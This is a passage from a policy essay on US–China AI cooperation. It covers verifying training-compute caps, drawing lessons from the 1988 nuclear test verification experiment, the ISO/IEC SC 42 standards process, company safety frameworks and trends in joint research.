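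Undeclared sites are probably the weakest point in checking compliance. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. A satellite-image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, but missed all four of the smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

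Electricity records have a similar limitation. AI data centres draw steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The 10,000-chip figure rests on one public study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but it also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think hiding a site near the upper end would be difficult. Whistleblowers may be the best remedy, because a large site needs staff, but they are most useful in countries where people can safely talk.

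Finally, someone has to respond to a breach, and the technical literature is least helpful on how to do this. Koopmanschap and Barten cover detection but don't model how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement. The obvious response is for the other side to resume its own training, which it can do quickly only if it has kept its chips and staff ready. A state that cheats can exploit any delay by disputing the evidence, particularly if the accuser got it from a spy and can't show it. Switching off the cheating state's chips doesn't undo a finished training run, because that state can keep a copy of the model elsewhere.

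### How much computing a hidden site could do

The size of a training run depends on four quantities:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Suppose a hidden site has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is close to the H100's rating for a number format common in training. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data. If they average 40% of their rated speed during a training run, the site performs 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds). That is more than OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4.

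The same calculation gives the time a site of each size would need to reach the caps in the published proposals.

| Hidden site | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 chips | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 chips | 1 MW | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 100 chips | 0.1 MW | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |

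A stricter cap is much harder to police. To break the 10²⁷ cap within a year, a country would have to hide close to 100,000 chips, which inspectors would have a fair chance of finding by satellite. It could break the 10²⁴ cap in a month with 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building. The proposal that is meant to provide the most safety therefore depends most on finding small sites, and inspectors are worst at that task.

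Newer chips would shorten these times. Chips three times as fast would cut each one to a third, though they might also draw more power. A country could also link several small sites over the internet and train one model across them. This is usually less efficient than training in one place, but developers are working on methods that pass less data between sites.

### How better algorithms erode a fixed cap

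Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the number needed for a given ability halves every *h* years, then after *t* years it has fallen to

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/h),

where C(0) is the number needed when the treaty starts. Suppose the number halves every year and the cap stays at 10²⁵. After three years, a perfectly legal run produces a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁵ operations at the start.

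To keep the same models out of reach, the two countries would have to lower the cap to 1.25 × 10²⁴. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could reach the original cap in 289 days and the new one in 36. Inspectors would have to look for smaller sites each year to maintain the same protection.

A looser cap lasts longer. If the computation needed for an ability halves every year, an ability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁵ after 6.6 years, or after 4.4 years if the halving takes eight months. These rates are assumptions, and progress on one kind of task may be a poor guide to progress on another, but any steady improvement eventually lets a site that nobody can find develop the ability.

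Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but accept that later advances would weaken it. They propose banning dangerous research partly for this reason. Such a ban is harder to check than a cap on training, since a few people with modest computers can work on a better algorithm and carry the result in their heads.

### The nuclear test experiment of 1988

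The United States and the Soviet Union also faced a measurement problem in the 1980s. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country had ratified it, though both said they were observing it. For most of the 1980s, the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

The accusation depended on how analysts interpreted seismic waves, and *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) argues that the government's interpretation was wrong. American analysts had based their formula mainly on explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. Explosions in cooler regions therefore looked larger than they were. The formula put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. The analysts knew that their estimates of Soviet tests needed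 a correction, but they adopted only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet explosions.

President Ronald Reagan wanted a different method, CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast it shortens indicates the size of the explosion. Weapons specialists from both countries met in Geneva in 1987 to help settle the dispute. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, they arranged a trial with one explosion in each country, and both sides would take measurements at both sites. In a statement (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House said it hoped the trial would persuade the Soviets to accept CORRTEX.

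Soviet specialists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each side used its own method of tracking the shock wave through the rock, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The Nevada result was awkward for the American government because CORRTEX put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. Soviet seismic stations, which American officials had dismissed as unreliable, measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. CORRTEX could be off by 30%, so its reading didn't prove a violation. But it showed that a country that complied could appear to cheat, even when its own experts made the measurement at home with the instrument they preferred.

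At Semipalatinsk, the Americans measured a Soviet explosion at close range and could use the result to calibrate their seismic readings. The Soviets also gave them the yields of five earlier tests. In 1990, the US government stopped repeating its charge of likely Soviet violations. That September, the Senate consented to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, both with new verification rules.

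Participants also valued the contact. Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons scientist, said both sides had developed trust by working step by step. But the experiment came during a broader thaw under Mikhail Gorbachev, so better relations made the visits possible and also resulted from them.

Van der Vink and Paine are much more critical, arguing that the Reagan and Bush administrations promoted CORRTEX to delay a complete test ban. CORRTEX needs a hole beside the bomb, so it cannot find a secret test, and a complete ban would have depended on seismic stations instead. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, said in 1988 that some colleagues saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues because they helped delay a ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which ran a rival seismic project inside the Soviet Union, so he had a stake in the argument. But Gaffney's account is hard to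 dismiss, since he had served in the administration he was describing.

### Researching verification before agreeing on a limit

Some supporters of AI limits want rivals to work first on ways to check compliance. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a newsletter article, cites the 1988 experiment as a model and calls for several different designs, so that governments have a choice. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter makes a similar request. Governments could take part in this work without promising to slow down, and Bucknall and colleagues rate verification research as one of the less risky subjects for rivals to cooperate on.

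An AI version could use a small test cluster in each country, with no valuable models on it. American and Chinese engineers would attach their own meters, the host would run programs of known size, and both teams would compare their readings. Then the host would try to fool the meters. The tests would need to include both countries' chips, because a meter calibrated on Nvidia hardware might be inaccurate on a Chinese chip, just as the Nevada formula was inaccurate for Alaska.

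The precedent supports this idea less strongly than its advocates suggest. By 1988 the two sides had had an agreed limit for 14 years, so the scientists knew what number they had to measure and how accurately. American and Chinese engineers would not know whether to design for a cap of 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ operations, and the better method may depend on the cap. The governments could give them two or three possible caps to work with, without endorsing any.

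A meter on a declared cluster would also share CORRTEX's weakness, since it could not detect a secret site. A joint project that studied only meters would leave that problem, the hardest one, unsolved even if it succeeded. It could also become an excuse for postponing a limit, as van der Vink and Paine say happened with nuclear testing. A deadline and an agreed standard of accuracy would make that harder, although a government that wanted to delay could still dispute the results. Even so, the project would cost little, and if a disaster created a demand for limits, negotiators would have a tested method to use.

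### How much proof is enough

A country can gain by breaking a cap that nobody checks, and the repeated-game condition shows that slow detection increases the temptation. But checks can deter cheating without being perfect, because a country that plans to cheat can't choose which way the measurement error will fall. In the 1970s, American seismic estimates of nuclear tests were accurate to within a factor of two, so 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of producing a reading at or below the 150-kiloton limit, and the same chance of producing one above 600, although officials later claimed that the margin of error let the Soviets test safely at 300.

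Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford accepted estimates of a nuclear test's size that were accurate only to within a factor of two. They reasoned that one oversized test might escape accurate measurement but would bring little military advantage, while a long series would be noticed. Reagan rejected similar evidence as inadequate, although the instruments had not become worse. The standard of proof evidently depended on how much each administration wanted the treaty. Nixon and Ford's reasoning is less reassuring for AI, where a single undetected training run might be enough to produce a dangerous model or a valuable lead.

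Fear of a shared disaster could lower the standard further, because a secret training run might also endanger the government conducting it. Suppose a government values the lead from such a run at 2 and the damage to itself from losing control of the model at 100. Cheating is worthwhile only if the government thinks the chance of that disaster is below 2%. A government that believed the chance was 5% would have reason to keep to the cap even without inspectors, while one that believed it was 1% would still be tempted to cheat.

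Fear of AI would lead both governments to accept weaker proof of compliance only if each feared its own models. A government that worries mainly about its rival's models will want to build its own faster. Chan's account suggests that Chinese officials don't expect to lose control of a model soon, and Trump has compared the danger to a hoax, so neither government is likely to accept weaker proof out of fear for now.

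## Technical standards

American and Chinese engineers have been writing AI standards together since April 2018, when a new international committee on AI held its first meeting in Beijing. They continued through a trade war, several rounds of export controls and two changes of US president. Standards require much less inspection and trust than a cap on training runs would, because countries can read a published standard before deciding whether to use it.

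The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee 42 (SC 42) handles AI. Each country's national standards body casts one vote. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, votes for the United States, and the Standardization Administration of China, a government agency, votes for China.

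### From proposal to publication

SC 42 has worked under new rules since 5 October 2026, the effective date given in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Newsletter No.10 (Q2 2026)* (2026). The joint directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) set out each step.

If an American company wants an international standard for testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, it can't propose one itself. It has to persuade ANSI, another national body, or an outside organisation with the right to propose work. ISO lists the World Trade Organization (WTO), the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) among these outside organisations. These organisations can comment on drafts but have no vote.

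The proposer nominates a project leader and supplies a first draft, or at least an outline. SC 42's participating members, the national bodies with a vote on its proposals, then have 12 weeks to decide, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. The proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast. At least five of the members in favour must also promise to send experts, so that approved projects have people to work on them.

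Those experts write the draft in a working group, which every project must now have (ISO, 2026). The whole committee then has at least eight weeks to comment on the draft, and it must respond to every comment. The chair decides when the members have reached consensus. Consensus doesn't have to be unanimous, but no important group should still be firmly opposed on a major point. Opponents have a right to be heard and to appeal, but no veto.

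All national bodies, including those that don't take part in SC 42, then have 12 weeks to vote on the draft. If it passes without technical changes, ISO and IEC publish it. If the working group makes technical changes, the national bodies usually vote again on a final text within six weeks.

With the usual periods, the three votes and one round of comments take 38 weeks, not counting drafting time. A project that hasn't reached the final vote within 36 months is cancelled automatically, although the committee can ask for one extension of up to a year.

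### One ballot in numbers

Here is an invented vote on the chatbot test, using SC 42's 49 participating members.

| | In favour | Against, with technical reasons | Against, without technical reasons | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Participating members** | 30 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| **Other national bodies** | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. That leaves 41 votes from participating members, of which 30 are in favour. This is 73%, more than the required two-thirds. The draft also fails if more than a quarter of all the votes counted are negative. Here 12 of 51 are negative, or 23.5%, so the draft passes.

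If the four members who gave no technical reasons had given some, 30 of the 45 participating members, exactly two-thirds, would have supported the draft. But it would have failed because 16 of all 55 votes, or 29%, would have been negative. The committee could then revise the draft and hold another vote, ask for more comments, turn it into a lower-status technical specification, or cancel the project.

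If 51 votes count, it takes 13 to block a draft standard. China would therefore need 12 other national bodies to vote with it, and so would the United States. To get a standard approved, either would have to persuade many smaller countries.

### Who runs the committee

SC 42 has grown quickly. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating members, 16 observers and 6 published standards. By September 2025 it had 49 participating members, 26 observers and 40 published standards, with another 61 projects under way, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). A more recent catalogue page, iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, lists 45 published standards.

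The United States has the strongest position in the committee's leadership. ANSI runs the secretariat, and an American, Wael William Diab, has chaired the committee since it began and will stay until the end of 2027. The post matters because the chair judges whether the members have reached consensus. Americans hold four of the 19 posts in the business plan. People from Ireland's national body also hold four, which suggests that a small country can gain influence by doing the work.

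China holds one leadership post, with Ning Sun heading the working group on computational methods. The group's previous leader, Tangli Liu, is also a Chinese engineer (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). China has also regularly hosted meetings, including JTC 1's November 2025 meeting in Chengdu (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025).

The committee's routine business seems harmonious. *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) records that the resolutions at its October 2024 meeting in Versailles passed unanimously, except where the minutes noted otherwise. However, many such resolutions only start a project or set up a group, so members have little reason to oppose them.

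### Why rivals take part

Companies want to sell the same product in many countries. If American and Chinese customers both accept a certificate based on one standard, a company needs one audit instead of two. Standards also let products from different makers work together, but this matters less for AI safety than for phones because chatbots don't have to connect to each other.

WTO rules also give states a legal reason to help shape international standards. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments that regulate a product must generally base their rules on the relevant international standard if there is one. They can depart from it when it would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, and the agreement lists national security as one. A rule that follows an international standard is also presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A country that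 gets its preferred method into the standard can therefore defend that method more easily at home, and rivals will find it harder to keep out products that use it.

China and the United States both have a reason to help write international standards even if they expect little from cooperation, because a country that stays away may still have to follow them. China adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, as a national standard in 2024 without changing its requirements, so Chinese and American companies can now follow the same rules.

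States that take part in standards work to protect their own interests are still cooperating if the result is a text that both sides use. This kind of cooperation is also more likely to last than cooperation that depends on goodwill, because a quarrel between the two presidents doesn't make the foreign market less valuable.

### How 5G ended up with two coding methods

Channel coding adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can find and correct errors picked up during radio transmission. In 2016 companies in 3GPP, the international partnership that writes mobile phone standards, had to choose a coding method for 5G. Qualcomm, Samsung and others wanted low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which Robert Gallager had invented at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1960. Huawei and most other Chinese companies wanted polar codes, which the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan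 had published in 2009. A third group wanted to keep the turbo codes used in 4G.

The choice was partly about money, because the owner of a patent that every 5G phone needs can charge every phone maker. In 2021 Huawei said it would charge up to $2.50 per 5G phone for its patents.

At a meeting in Lisbon in October 2016, the companies agreed to use LDPC codes for long blocks of data. The next month in Reno, Nevada, they argued late into the night before agreeing to use LDPC codes for all ordinary data and polar codes for the control channel, which carries short instructions such as when a phone should transmit.

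In the earlier payoff table for choosing a standard, one side had to accept the other's method. The 5G negotiators instead used each side's method for part of the standard. This division also made technical sense, since polar codes work well for short messages, but it meant that every 5G phone has to handle both methods. Both camps preferred this to a long delay or two incompatible kinds of 5G.

The compromise was harder to defend at home. In 2018 Chinese internet users accused Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, of betraying the country by supporting LDPC codes at one stage of the talks. Lenovo's founder publicly defended the company, and Huawei thanked Lenovo for its support. A company that expects this kind of attack is less free to back a rival's method, even if its engineers think that method is better.

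### Why WAPI failed at ISO

WAPI is a Chinese method for securing wireless networks. In 2003 the Chinese government announced that wireless devices sold in China would have to use it, with a final deadline of 1 June 2004. The encryption algorithm was secret, and foreign companies could get it only by working with one of about two dozen approved Chinese firms. Intel said it would stop selling its wireless chips in China rather than comply. After protests from the US government, China postponed the requirement indefinitely in April 2004.

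China then tried to make WAPI an international standard through the ISO and IEC fast-track procedure, since replaced under the 2026 rules. WAPI competed with 802.11i, a security method from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association based in the United States. The Chinese authorities published WAPI's encryption algorithm in January 2006, too late to win over the other countries. In March, the national bodies approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI. China complained of unfair conduct and appealed unsuccessfully. It tried again in 2009 and gave up in 2011.

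China lost the vote on WAPI but still got part of what it wanted by setting conditions on access to its own market. From 2009, the Chinese government approved mobile phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI, so foreign phone makers added it.

Timing probably explains much of the difference between the two cases. Nobody had sold a 5G phone in 2016, so there were no products to protect. By 2006 companies had sold huge numbers of Wi-Fi devices, and most countries had little to gain from a second security method, especially one that outsiders had only just been able to examine. This is a reason to negotiate AI test methods soon, before American and Chinese companies and regulators build their systems around different ones.

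Good encryption standards publish the method and keep only the keys secret, so countries can agree on the method without being able to read each other's messages. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could similarly agree on a framework for protecting model weights, as they have for cryptographic equipment, while each company keeps its own security measures confidential. A test for dangerous capabilities could also have a public procedure and secret questions.

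### How the United States exempted standards work from export controls

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which names organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with controlled goods or technology. Huawei belonged to many standards bodies, and American companies weren't sure whether explaining a technical proposal at a meeting Huawei attended would count as an illegal export, so some of them participated less or stayed quiet.

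Huawei could go on speaking, so the restriction weakened American influence more than Chinese influence. In April 2020 a group of senators that included Marco Rubio, James Inhofe and Tom Cotton, all strong critics of China, asked the government to fix the problem. The Commerce Department changed the rules three times:

- In June 2020 it let American companies share less sensitive technology with Huawei without a licence, if they did so to develop or revise a standard.
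- In September 2022 it extended this to every organisation on the Entity List and added software and some encryption technology. Other listed Chinese companies attended the same meetings, so an exemption for Huawei alone had left much of the uncertainty in place.
- In July 2024 it adopted a broader definition of standards work, which also covers activities such as checking whether a product meets a standard.

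Siddiqui and colleagues credit the exemptions for standards work to President Biden, but the first dates from Trump's first term. Both administrations granted exemptions even as they tightened other controls on China, which is some of the best evidence that standards work can continue despite the rivalry.

The exemption covers only technology under the lightest controls, and only work on standards intended for publication. It would help American and Chinese engineers write a common procedure for reporting test results, but it would be much less useful for a confidential test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

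### What the AI standards cover

SC 42 has made the most progress on terminology and management standards. ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms such as "AI system" and "machine learning". ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. The organisation writes an AI policy, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, chooses measures to address them, and fixes any that don't work. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

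The certificate covers the process and leaves decisions about risk to the company. If two companies find that their models give a would-be poisoner the same amount of help, one can release its model and the other can withhold its own, and both can keep their certificates as long as they followed their procedures.

| Subject | Where international standards stood in SC 42's 2025 plan |
|---|---|
| Terms and concepts | Published in 2022; an amendment was under way |
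| Managing AI in an organisation | Published in 2023 |
| Requirements for the auditors who certify this | Published in 2025 |
| Assessing an AI system's effects on people | Guidance published in 2025 |
| Data quality, bias and explainability | Several documents published in 2024 and 2025 |
| Testing of AI systems in general | A series in progress, with some parts at least five years away |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | No project listed |
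| Tests of frontier models for help with weapons or for loss of control | No project listed |
| Artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) | A "potential" topic, at least five years away |

The plan also includes work on the risks of generative AI, which may be closer to these subjects. But the bottom rows matter most for extreme risks. China leads the working group on computational methods, which lists artificial general intelligence as a possible topic, so it could strongly influence how that work begins.

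### Company safety frameworks

Companies' own safety frameworks go further on dangerous capabilities. They describe which capabilities would lead a company to consider a model too dangerous to release or develop without stronger safeguards. Anthropic published one of the first in September 2023.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 turned this into a shared practice. The companies promised to set their own limits on risk, to be accountable and open about how they managed it, and to publish their frameworks by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Bucknall and colleagues counted thirteen developers that had agreed to publish frameworks, in addition to those that already had.

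Siddiqui and colleagues note that Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments although China's government did not join the ministers' statement at the same summit. A company could therefore accept an international promise without its government negotiating one. But Zhipu missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework. Ten months after that deadline, in December 2025, METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, and none was Chinese.

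In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, helped to organise them. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models and be open about what the models can and can't do. These commitments overlap a good deal with Western practice, but they don't require each company to set a level of risk at which it would stop.

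In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety consultancy, published the closest Chinese equivalent to a Western framework. It sets thresholds for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This shows that Chinese experts are willing to write thresholds down, although the framework doesn't bind the companies that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

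By 2026 the Western documents were no longer purely voluntary. A California law that took effect in January requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain how they use national and international standards in it. The law could make an international standard on thresholds more valuable, because these developers would have to explain how they use it. The Chinese industry commitments remain voluntary in form.

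Bucknall and colleagues suggest that governments could agree on how to judge a framework, how to set thresholds, and what a company should do when a model crosses one. This would bring the two sets of company promises closer together without requiring either country to adopt the other's law. It would also raise the question of how much danger is too much, which SC 42 has so far avoided.

### Are standards the easy area?

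Rivals keep working on standards when other cooperation breaks down, which is the strongest evidence that standards are an easy area for cooperation. But AI changes much faster than a standards committee works. SC 42 set up a group to consider a management standard in October 2019, approved the project a year later and published the result in December 2023. ChatGPT came out when the drafting was nearly finished. Updating the vocabulary is slow too. In April 2024 the committee gave an amendment to it a 36-month timetable, with publication due in October 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024).

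If members accepted a proposal for a frontier test in January 2027, they would have until January 2030 under the new rules to bring it to a final vote, or until 2031 with an extension. The threat of cancellation may speed up the paperwork, but it can't make American and Chinese experts agree, and it could tempt them to leave out a disputed section to meet the deadline.

Drafters could partly avoid the problem by standardising methods that change slowly, such as how many times testers try each request, how they record the answers and how they report uncertainty. These methods should still make sense after several generations of models. Drafters could put the test questions in a separate collection that experts update every few months. A technical specification is also quicker to agree on than a full standard because it doesn't need the same series of votes.

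Powerful countries and companies can also shape standards to their own advantage. Bucknall and colleagues argue that Chinese companies have pushed standards that suit them through the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and that China can then impose these standards on foreign companies by citing international trade rules. They add that such misuse is the exception, and that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

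SC 42's voting rules prevent any single country from forcing a text through, but they offer less protection against the influence of companies. More than 800 experts work on the committee's projects, and a large company can afford to send people to meetings year after year, while a university or a consumer group often can't. American and Chinese companies could both favour a weak safety test because it would save them money, so their agreement would not show that the test protects other people.

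The most serious objection is that standards committees reach agreement by leaving out the hard question, as SC 42 did when it let each company decide which risks to accept. Protocols are low-risk for rivals because they record what both sides already know, but for the same reason they add little knowledge about dangerous models.

Supporters can reply that states could agree on how to measure a risk without agreeing on how much of it to allow. There are international standards for measuring noise, for example, and cities that use the same method can still set different limits. If Washington and Beijing had a common way to measure whether a model helps with weapons, each could understand the other's results even if they disagreed about the acceptable score. If they later wanted a shared limit, they would already agree on how to measure it.

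That reply works only if SC 42 or another body writes the measuring standard. A common vocabulary and management system don't measure anything about a dangerous model. The next step would be to propose a test of frontier models, with a public procedure and confidential questions. Five national standards bodies would have to offer experts before the work could begin, and it would be a good sign if China and the United States were both among them.

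## Scientific collaboration

American and Chinese researchers can work together to develop a working test for deception in AI models, which has to exist before a committee can standardise it. They can also jointly assess existing research, so that governments start from the same evidence, or run the same tests on the same model and compare results.

Researchers in the United States and China often write papers together, although these papers make up a shrinking share of what the two countries publish. There are also joint assessments, but the United States has stopped supporting them. Government institutes have run joint tests, so far without China.

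### How much the two countries publish together

In 2021 American and Chinese researchers published 9,660 AI papers together, about five times as many as in 2010 and nearly three times as many as American and British researchers did, according to HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI. ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, notes that the number of US–China papers across all subjects reportedly fell 5% that year, with no similar decline in AI.

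Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2025. They say international collaboration peaked in 2017–2021, and they call the period from 2022 one of "strategic bifurcation".

The most recent count covers NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Knight, in *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, found 141 papers written jointly by American and Chinese laboratories, or 2.7% of the total. The share had barely changed from the year before, when it was 3.0%, or 134 of 4,497 papers. Knight used an AI coding tool to sort the papers, and a few misread affiliations could reverse the slight decline.

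Counts can rise while two countries drift apart, because both publish more every year. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, corrects for this with a measure of intensity:

intensity = joint papers / √(US papers × Chinese papers)

Suppose the United States and China each publish 1,000 papers, including 100 joint papers, which gives an intensity of 10%. Later the United States publishes 1,500 and China publishes 6,000, including 150 joint papers. The number of joint papers has risen by half, but intensity has dropped to 5%.

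The institute applied this measure to more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies, including AI. Joint work peaked in 2019, and its intensity has been gradually returning to its 2005 level, according to The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. American scientists were involved in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and slightly more than a quarter by late 2025, though the United States was still China's largest partner.

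American and Chinese AI researchers began to grow apart before most of the policies that people blame for it. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, estimated how many AI papers two countries would share if each kept its total foreign collaboration but chose its partners at random. Collaboration between the US and China fell further and further below that baseline from the 2000s to 2021, when the data end, which was before the main US controls on AI chips. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both countries over the same period, so laboratories there may be able to work with American and Chinese partners who find it hard to work with each other.

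*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) covers 13 top AI conferences and finds that the US–China pair accounted for about 12.4% of international collaboration in 2020–2024, more than any other pair, but only about 8% in machine learning. International work in machine learning also fell steeply, and the researchers suspect worsening US–China relations were the cause. But their data also show company involvement in machine learning papers falling to 11% in the same years, when technology companies were publishing heavily. Missing records of where authors worked could explain both declines, so the fall in international work deserves less weight.

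### Joint work on AI safety

Data on safety research are more limited. Bucknall and colleagues found that China was American researchers' largest foreign partner, but they excluded 2023 and 2024 because the records were incomplete. Their data therefore don't cover the years in which AI safety became a diplomatic subject.

A narrower study, *Whose fairness?* (2026), looks at research on bias in AI. Of the 389 papers with American authors, 13 had Chinese co-authors and 29 had British ones. China ranks fourth among American partners, behind Britain, Canada and Germany. Bias depends heavily on each country's laws and social groups, which may make it a less natural subject for the United States and China to study together than, say, testing whether a model can copy itself.

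Chinese researchers are doing more safety work. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* cites a database kept by Concordia AI, the Beijing consultancy, in which Chinese output rose from about two papers a month in 2023 to 50–60 a month by mid-2026. Many of the papers closely resemble Western ones. This makes joint work easier to start because both sides already recognise the same problems, but it also means neither needs the other to study them.

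CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports a larger change. Chinese papers on responsible AI at selected conferences rose from 322 in 2024 to 812 in 2025, while American ones fell from 788 to 394. The American total halved exactly in one year, which looks odd, and a change in how the compilers chose or classified papers might account for some of the drop.

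### Why scientists work with colleagues in a rival country

A researcher in California may write a paper with someone in Beijing for reasons that have little to do with diplomacy, such as that person having the right dataset or having been in the same doctoral programme. Academics also benefit from being cited, and AlShebli, Memon and colleagues found that papers written jointly by Chinese and American researchers had more impact than comparable papers from either country alone (*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*). The difference may instead arise because joint teams attract better researchers, which matching papers on measurable features can't fully rule out.

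Migration matters even more. AlShebli and colleagues found that scientists who move between China and the United States keep working with people in the country they left. Most move to the United States. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers working there in 2025, only one had gone the other way, according to a Carnegie study of NeurIPS authors described in IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives*.

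Chinese graduates are now less likely to leave the country. In the same study, 69% of researchers with a Chinese undergraduate degree worked in China, up from 57% in 2022, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). China also overtook the United States in the share of sampled researchers working there, 41% to 34%. If personal ties lead to joint papers, American laboratories will have fewer Chinese co-authors in ten years because more students are staying in China today. Joint research could then decline even if governments lifted every restriction.

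That decline isn't certain. Chinese-educated researchers' share of the AI workforce in the United States rose by four percentage points. But many of them chose to go there years ago, so the effects of recent visa rules and research cuts may not have appeared yet.

### What gets in the way

Scholars have studied the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022, more than any other American restriction. It aimed at economic espionage but often prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications. The Strategist links the decline in joint research after its 2019 peak to such policies. But the pandemic closed borders and laboratories a few months after the peak, so timing alone can't separate the two causes.

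In a 2024 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Ruixue Jia and colleagues compared American life scientists who had previously worked with Chinese colleagues with those whose foreign partners were elsewhere. After the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018, the scientists with Chinese partners became less productive relative to the others, especially as measured by citations. Because the pandemic affected both groups, this is the strongest evidence that the investigations themselves did damage. The effect may be smaller in AI, where many researchers depend less on federal grants than life scientists do.

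In a 2023 survey of 1,304 Chinese-American scientists by Yu Xie and colleagues, 72% said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Scientists who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, but the results suggest that fear can damage collaboration. A researcher who hasn't been prosecuted can still stop writing to a colleague in Shanghai after seeing what happened to someone else.

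Sanctions lists have a similar effect. On 23 March 2026 the NeurIPS organisers published a handbook that appeared to bar Huawei, SenseTime and dozens of other Chinese organisations because it linked to a broad American sanctions database. The organisers reversed the decision four days later, apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). The organisers had meant to apply only a list of drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

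The correction didn't undo the harm. Dagens' *China boycotts US AI conference* reports that the China Association for Science and Technology stopped funding researchers to attend NeurIPS and said it would give the conference's papers less weight when judging academics. The China Computer Federation also protested but then accepted the explanation. When the US listing of Huawei caused similar confusion in standards bodies, the Commerce Department wrote an exemption. Most research intended for publication already falls outside US export rules, but a conference that fears a penalty may still exclude more people than the law requires.

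A bill introduced in Congress in May 2026 would further restrict collaboration by stopping American researchers from using federal money to work with blacklisted Chinese institutions or people, according to *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The bill would cover joint papers, shared data and the joint supervision of students. Washington has also restricted visas for Chinese graduate students linked to institutions that it associates with China's military. Beijing can now stop citizens from leaving the country for months or years if they violate export controls in ways that threaten China's technological security, InfoCom reports.

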